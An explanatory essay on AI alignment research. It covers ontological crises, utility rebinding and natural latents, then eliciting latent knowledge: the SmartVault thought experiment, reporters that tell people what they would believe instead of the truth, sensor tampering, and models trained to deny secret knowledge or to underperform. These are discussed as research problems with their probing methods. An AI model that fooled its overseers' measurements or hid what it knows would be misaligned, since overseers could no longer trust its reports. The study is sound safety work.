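Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would carry on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't draw this conclusion because none of its hypotheses contains protons. It has to explain the experiments with classical atoms, and the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent's goal now concerns diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer.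 Our diamonds contain no type-6 objects, so they have no value to the agent. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do next.

Ruling out quantum universes has the same effect on the agent's choices as allowing them but finding no diamonds in any of them. Suppose a similar agent gives a quantum universe a probability of 99.9% and the giant computer 0.1%. It can build a diamond factory here, or try to influence the world outside the computer, which would create 1,000 diamonds there if that world exists. The expected counts are:

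Factory: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0

Outside world: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

The agent chooses the second option, although it is almost certain that the outside world doesn't exist.

The car program had no term for ignition cables, but AIXI-atomic can represent anything a computer can simulate. Its predictions therefore remain accurate even after its goal stops referring to the diamonds its programmers had in mind.

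Programmers today could write the goal in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about these for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental. The problem could also appear without new physics, because a practical agent can't model the world atom by atom. It would represent an airplane's wings when working on aerodynamics and atoms when working on chemistry, and it might discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds. According to Arbital, such a change in representation will probably come much earlier than a discovery about what matter consists of.

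### Utility rebinding

The obvious repair is to replace "type-6 object" with "nucleus with six protons". Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for the general problem of restating a goal so that it refers to the right things in a new model of the world. (A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.) People often seem to restate their goals this way without effort, but nobody knows a general formula for it.

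Part of the difficulty is that the new model makes distinctions the old one lacked. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. The old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts, because "type 6" covered both. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but he already knew about neutrons when he wrote that definition. The choice can matter because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen, so someone who wanted diamonds to last forever would exclude it.

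Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People had little trouble with the category when they thought only about whole human minds. Suppose they now redefine "person" by the parts and abilities of brains. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human. It can plan and feel empathy but has no recursive language, the kind that can embed one sentence inside another. Even complete knowledge of its brain wouldn't settle whether the new definition should include it, so whoever writes the definition is partly deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

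An agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to identify its programmers. If its instructions describe them as made of fundamental carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to find any.

### A corridor with an extra square

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a formula for rebinding in very simple models, contrary to Arbital's statement that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula.

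In these models, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states o. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

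U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U₀(o)

To find φ, he also needs a translation ψ in the opposite direction. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse.) The two should satisfy the following as closely as possible:

T₁ˣ ≈ ψT₀ˣφ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ

T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣψ and A₀ ≈ A₁ψ

The first line means you can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating into the old model, taking the action there and translating back. You can also predict what the agent will observe. The second line is the same requirement with the models swapped. A program starts from random values for φ and ψ and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch. It measures mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

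De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The second row below shows the best translation from ten runs, rounded. The third row shows the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal, and the last row shows the utilities under the same translation for a different goal, standing on the old third square.

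| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

We can check the translation with one step left from new square 5, which leads to new square 4. In the old model, the corresponding step goes from square 4 to square 3. Translating old square 3 back gives new square 4 with 72% probability and new square 3 with 28%, so the models match fairly well but not perfectly.

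With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would want. The other goal sends it to new square 4, which is right if the programmer wanted the square next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted the third square from the left. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so we can't tell from either model which one the programmer meant, and the same problem arises with carbon-14.

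De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and meant it to start a discussion. It works only for finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. The search got stuck on different translations depending on where it started. The right end was an easy goal to carry over because the agent could sense it directly. Most importantly, the method needs a complete list of states for both models, which a trained network doesn't provide.

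### Categories that different minds might share

Arbital suggests restricting an agent's hypotheses to a language that people can inspect, built from objects, causes and categories. The best explanation of the agent's observations might then contain diamond as, say, category 803,844. Programmers could search for it by its structure, as something with four similar neighbors in a tetrahedral arrangement, or as the usual cause of pictures of diamonds. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed. This depends on good models of the world having a category for diamond.

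John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they will. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life. The third is that many different kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

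A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. When balls bounce around in a box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until detailed prediction is impossible. Conserved quantities such as total energy are still useful, so any system that predicts well should track them.

If the hypothesis is true, rebinding should often be easy. Wentworth points out in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that when people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they learned a new fact about trees rather than concluding that the things they had called trees were something else. A learned category of diamond might survive the discovery of protons in the same way.

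Several commenters doubted that this extends to everything people care about. One thought "tree" was a more plausible natural abstraction than "justice", which probably depends on the social instincts that humans happened to evolve. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, though sometimes it doesn't exist. Although the navigators and the anthropologists have the same kind of brain, they had great difficulty understanding each other's concepts.

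The same commenter gave what amounts to a real case of rebinding. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, with no upper limit. After the invention of the airplane, this would have let them forbid flights overhead, so the law changed. The old concept of ownership didn't determine where the limit should be, so people chose one that preserved most of what they valued about owning land while permitting air travel.

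Wentworth considered the hypothesis an empirical claim that researchers didn't yet have the tools to test. Later comparisons between trained networks have found some convergence, though much of it is weak or disputed.

### Natural latents

The mathematical side of the theory has advanced further. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a translation in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same data, which comes in two parts, X₁ and X₂. They make identical predictions about the data but may explain it with different latent variables, quantities that a model infers and doesn't observe directly. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

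Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. Mediation means once you know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it very precisely from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once you know it, knowing how the molecules move in one portion barely helps you predict how they move in a distant one.

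Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural and Bob's variable satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Λ. This holds because both parts of the data contain Λ, and Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Bob might use something much more complicated than temperature, but he could calculate the temperature from it.

They also prove the converse. If Alice's variable satisfies mediation and she wants a guarantee that covers every variable Bob might use, her variable must be natural. Bob could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's variable must then follow from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must follow from X₂ alone as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

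The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first result is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

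Diamond may well be a natural latent in the right setting. Either of two distant pieces of a crystal would be enough to identify it as diamond. Once we know that the crystal is diamond, and a few other facts such as its temperature, we can learn little about the vibrations in one piece from those in the other. If diamond is a natural latent, a model built on quantum fields that explained what the pieces have in common would also determine whether the crystal is diamond, even if the model didn't refer to atoms.

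However, the guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way and that Bob's variable explains everything the parts share. Natural latents also don't always exist. The heights of two sisters are correlated, but neither height is enough to work out the genes and upbringing behind the correlation, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find which of a network's internal vectors correspond to Λ. Without the two conditions, agreement about the data guarantees little. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that a person's and a network's ontologies could in principle be completely different, but doesn't expect this.

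Another strong assumption is that the agents make identical predictions, and slightly different ones may not be good enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post in the same line of work, describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. A partial repair, added to the post later, limits how far the latents can differ if both agents construct them by one particular method, but the limit gets looser as the number of variables grows.

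One commenter replied that big changes like this may be appropriate, because a short paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain and transform how researchers think about it. This is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but it is a problem for the diamond maximizer, whose goal has to survive this kind of discovery. Nuclear physics also rested on a modest number of experiments.

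The theory is still developing. An online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in a proof that would have extended the result to a looser, probabilistic kind of latent. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole hierarchies of concepts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has separate variables for the position of each group and each cluster, and any single point should be enough to estimate the variables that apply to it. If two models do this perfectly, each concept in one, combined with the more general concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Natural latents are the special case with one shared concept.

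### When nobody writes the goal down

Trained models contain no line of code that counts type-6 objects. A critic commenting on Arbital's article argued that the whole problem is an artifact of the toy example. Diamond is so simple, the critic said, that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, an approach everyone agrees would fail for realistic goals. A system that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same ability to recognize programmers after its model of physics changed.

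This is a convincing reply to AIXI-atomic. A current language model can explain that diamonds are made of carbon, that carbon nuclei are made of protons and neutrons, and that none of this makes diamonds unreal. It can also discuss whether carbon-14 should count.

But the problem of unknown representation remains, because a model can have a category without using it to guide its behavior. Suppose developers train a robot by rewarding it for collecting diamonds. If every glittering stone in its training was a diamond, "diamond" and "glittering stone" fit the rewards equally well. The robot may represent the difference perfectly and still pursue glittering stones, which will show only when it encounters cubic zirconia. Image classifiers that predicted the label "helmet" from a military uniform had learned this kind of shortcut. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes it more likely that the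 robot has a category for diamond, but "glittering stone" might be just as natural.

Trained models can also require rebinding without any change in physics. A developer might use a probe to detect when a model is representing a diamond. Further training can change the model's internal vectors, but the probe, like the count of type-6 objects, still refers to the old ones. Someone then has to check whether the probe detects the same thing as before and, if not, fit a new one.

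The critic conceded that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought the diamond maximizer was a strange way to describe it. A version of that problem arises even for a model that only has to report truthfully whether a diamond is still where its owner left it.

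## The SmartVault: translating a model's knowledge into human terms

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that has to guard a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. The diamond's owner watches through a camera.

The system depends on a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage without needing to understand the actions, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated footage.

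Some actions make the footage look good without keeping the diamond safe. A plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture in front of the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system could find plans that fool those too.

To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and they call the problem of getting a model to report it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They have no formal definition of "know", but they roughly mean that something in the network's computation reliably tracks a fact, and that the network predicts well because of it.

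### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in English. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds what the predictor's internal states represent about the diamond and puts it in human terms. The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Here are their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?":

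| Stage | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody comes | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training | A thief carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training | A thief takes it and tapes a snapshot over the lens | A crooked snapshot | No | No |
| Later | A thief takes it after feeding the camera a perfect recording | A diamond | No | Yes |
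| Later | A convincing picture of an empty pedestal blocks the lens | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

In the training cases the person's belief is correct, so both reporters match every label and training gives the direct translator no advantage. If people mislabel one case in a hundred, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes and so matches the wrong labels that the direct translator misses.

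The robot that learned to collect glittering stones had a similar problem, but its trainers could have fixed it by adding some cubic zirconia to the training examples. A theft that fools everyone is harder to add, because people can't label it correctly by watching the footage.

### From coordinates to locations

To describe what direct translation would involve, Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the person and the predictor both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. One of the person's variables is the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, but none for the diamond's location.

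In this case the translation is easy to write:

InVault ↔ ∃x ∃y ∃z (Inside(x, y, z) ∧ Contents(x, y, z) = diamond)

The diamond is in the vault exactly when its position is inside the vault's walls. If the vault extends from 0 to 10 meters in each direction, a diamond at (4, 7, 1) is in the vault and one at (40, 7, 1) is not. "Inside a robber's pack" is harder to translate, because the pack moves and the translator also has to find it among the coordinates.

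### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works however the predictor represents the world. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it could fail.

The builder might ask someone to operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while the observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter could instead imitate an observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody has discovered.

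So the builder has AI assistants teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest, though making them honest is a hard problem, and still find a counterexample. Training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than producing an explanation that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could be much easier to train than one that also explains why. With similar resources, the predictor could therefore stay ahead of what people understand.

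The builder's last idea, a speculative method called imitative generalization, is to skip the explanations and search directly for the changes to a person's model of the world that would let them predict the footage best. The builder hopes people would learn how transistors behave, for example, and keep their concept of a diamond. But the best predictive model might contain no variables for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the footage accurately but couldn't use it to label whether the diamond was still there.

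### When no simple mapping exists

This last counterexample, an ontology mismatch, led Christiano and colleagues to focus on ontology identification. This is their term for a special case of ELK in which the predictor is a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the person's, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They were unsure whether this case made up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved.

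In the standard example of a mismatch, a predictor uses deeper physics than people do. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this as a helpful picture but not very likely. A predictor could also work at a higher level of abstraction than people do. It might forecast social trends from patterns in how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

They worried most about messy mismatches, in which a network's internal states don't resemble any concept people would recognize. Researchers could recognize some structures inside the language models of 2021 but could not recognize many others. A translator for such a model might need a long list of special cases instead of the one-line rule for coordinates.

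Translation may still be possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to receiving the program that simulates our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules themselves, but given the program, they might work out in a few years which parts correspond to everyday things. The right correspondence could be obvious once somebody found it, but the researchers had no general procedure for checking that a correspondence was correct.

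### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, a penalty on complexity might. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the penalty should favor the translator.

The counterexample is a very large predictor, because the translator may grow with the predictor while the human simulator depends on the human model, which stays the same size. If describing how a person reasons takes a million bits, a complexity penalty would favor a translator of 100,000 bits over the simulator, but not one of ten million. Counting the people in a room is fairly simple for a predictor that represents solid bodies, but more complicated for one that represents only atoms or fields.

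Penalizing computation time seems more promising. The human simulator has to reason through the evidence to answer a single question, whereas the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But looking up the answer could also be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, and the human simulator may be quick if the training questions are easy. Christiano and colleagues left open whether cleverly chosen difficult questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

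Another penalty is based on the order in which the predictor computes things. It has to represent the theft before it can finish computing the footage, so the penalty applies to a reporter that needs the finished footage. The breaker responds with a careful thief who first makes the camera show a diamond permanently, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At that point people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either safety or the belief in safety will give its wrong answer sooner than the translator can finish.

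The builder can also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. This would penalize the human simulator, which needs only the footage that every predictor produces. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by including a check that makes it output nonsense for every predictor except the intended one. This check is short if the predictor is simple to describe, for example if it applies a few laws to a vast number of atoms.

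Finally, people could compare the reporter's answers in two nearly identical thefts, only one of which leaves visible signs of tampering. A bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent across such pairs, though Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is "very far from watertight".

All these counterexamples are hypothetical. A method loses the game if it has one conceivable failure, so losing doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

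### Making the answers true by reinterpretation

One critic argued on logical grounds that ruling out the human simulator wouldn't be enough. A translator is in effect a dictionary that links words to parts of the predictor. The training labels require only that the dictionary make people's answers true, and many dictionaries can do that.

A predictor might have one variable for whether a diamond is in the vault and another for whether light from something diamond-shaped reaches the camera. If the two variables agree in every training case, a dictionary can link "the diamond is in the vault" to the variable for light and make every training label true. The reporter will then answer "yes" when a thief has replaced the diamond with a glass copy. The critic's extreme case relies on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true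 under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore work out what a person would say, then construct a dictionary that makes it true.

There are good replies to the extreme case. A reporter that has already computed the person's answer doesn't need to construct a dictionary, so it is a human simulator with an extra step. If the reporter had to use the same dictionary for all footage, it couldn't construct a new one for each answer. More varied training cases would also rule out many accidental dictionaries.

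But the variable for light is a real difficulty, because that reporter reads the wrong parts of the predictor's internal states. This makes it neither a human simulator nor the translator people want. The critic proposed training reporters on the judgments of researchers who have studied the network's parts, so that the labels would also contain information about the predictor. This would require much better tools for interpreting networks, and the reporter would copy the researchers' systematic mistakes.

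Even a correct translation can leave out what matters. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a plan had turned the owner's jadeite into nephrite then, a faithful reporter would have confirmed that the jade was still in the vault, even if the owner needed jadeite. The critic suggested that a reporter should warn people when an answer depends on a distinction they don't know about.

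### Information the labels don't contain

Other critics doubted that any fully automatic method could learn the right translation from easy cases and also guarantee safety. Suppose a method always produces a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't label. You could add such cases to the training data and repeat the process. If the process never got stuck, it would eventually cover every case, including ones so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them.

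How people should revise a concept depends on what they care about. If a machine rearranged a diamond into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, the owner probably wouldn't mind. A dog rearranged in this way would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Labels from somebody who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules wouldn't distinguish the harmless change from the deadly one, and it is unclear where else the method would get this information.

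Commenters replied that the argument assumes too much. They said that repeating the process can't create information, since anything it adds must already follow from the original data. They also said that the process could improve forever without covering everything. For example, a reporter might learn to ignore one more second of blank footage each time and never learn anything about fake diamonds. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility.

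Another reply is that the reporter can answer "unclear" in strange cases, and the system can choose plans under which the diamond is plainly safe. Christiano and colleagues similarly limited their problem to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. This reply is probably enough for the diamond but is less convincing for the dog, because the reporter would have to call the case unclear even though nothing about the animal would look unclear to the person who supplied the labels.

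### Looking for truth without labels

Experiments on language models have mostly tested a simpler question, which is whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's vectors for both, subtracts the average vector for each kind of ending to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No", and trains a linear probe to minimize:

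L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with the correct answers averaged 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began prompts with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of most models hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed about the same, at 83.8%.

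Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss has no special connection to truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss. This proves only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what the method finds in practice.

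When researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the probes were no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many of those trained by contrast-consistent search sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why this can happen. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, but the next most prominent one is not necessarily truth.

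In another version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect more sophisticated methods, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text. But they caution that their probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

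### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, with "Bob" in the prompt, the models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so they count 25 + 31 = 66 as true.

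The main test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. A probe trained this way could learn to detect either the truth or whatever the model is about to answer, since the two match whenever Alice is present. This is the same ambiguity as in the SmartVault. Probes in the models' middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

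Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is chance). On Bob's hard questions, the best probe scored 0.79. The floor was 0.53, for Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, for Alice's, so the probe recovered about 75% of the gap. When training was not limited to easy questions, the figure was 89%.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended. The researchers also built a detector that ignores the right answer and flags unusual internal activity. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

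These results are encouraging, because probes trained on easy, trusted cases often generalized in the intended way. But the models had learned to add, and much else, before anyone taught them Bob's mistakes. Light fine-tuning may leave the correct answer easy to find. It might be harder to find in a model that people had rewarded throughout its training for fooling them.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object in it, and lines of code written for a robber and a protector then change the list. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something shiny enough, something hard enough, and the word "Diamond" in its printed description. All three can be wrong, since the robber may leave a rock as hard as a diamond while other code makes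 the vault report maximum shine and print the expected word.

The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted programs. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements wrongly indicated a diamond. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that detects the diamond, without labels for the untrusted programs. Across this and three other datasets, Roger and colleagues' techniques beat simple methods in most cases but fell short of the best possible performance.

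### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it. One model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers compared methods that look inside the model with methods that only prompt it. The most effective were based on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model reveals the secret as it completes the sentence.

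*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that uses sparse autoencoders to locate the relevant internal states, tests whether they affect the output, and strengthens them. The method found latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that another group recovered almost all the hidden ability of models that underperformed because of a prompt or a missing password. That group first trained the models on worked examples from a weaker model, then used the weaker model to reward them.

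Researchers are also trying to change what models learn to report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a persona within the model to disclose what it has access to, instead of using an outside probe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good its evaluator is, so that developers can later ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal one. Christiano and colleagues' reporter that imitates a more thorough observer suggests how the second method could fail. The model might extrapolate to an evaluator who is very careful but still lacks the concept needed to describe the tampering.

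### Is there a real ontology mismatch in these tests?

None of these experiments builds in a mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones. The questions are about sums, film reviews, a user's gender or an object in a Python list, and the models learned these categories from text and code that people wrote. The difficulty is that a model withholds an answer or gives a wrong one. Once a probe finds the right internal state, nobody has to work out how to express it in English.

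Some researchers prefer to study censored models because these withhold knowledge they acquired in training, which is more realistic than keeping an artificial secret about a user's gender. But the censored facts are still ones that people can state and check.

One practical reason for this gap is that researchers need correct answers to grade a method. Mallen and colleagues note that experiments are impractical in areas where human experts struggle, because nobody could supply those answers. The closest case to a real mismatch may be "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network, but the mismatch was mild, and a person resolved it by guessing the right category.

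A simulation could provide a harder test while still recording where the diamond really was. A researcher could train a predictor on the coordinates of many moving objects, label only the easy cases in terms of rooms and bags, and hide some of the thefts from the camera. The researcher would still have to check whether the network had learned rooms and bags for itself, because if it had, there would be no mismatch to test.
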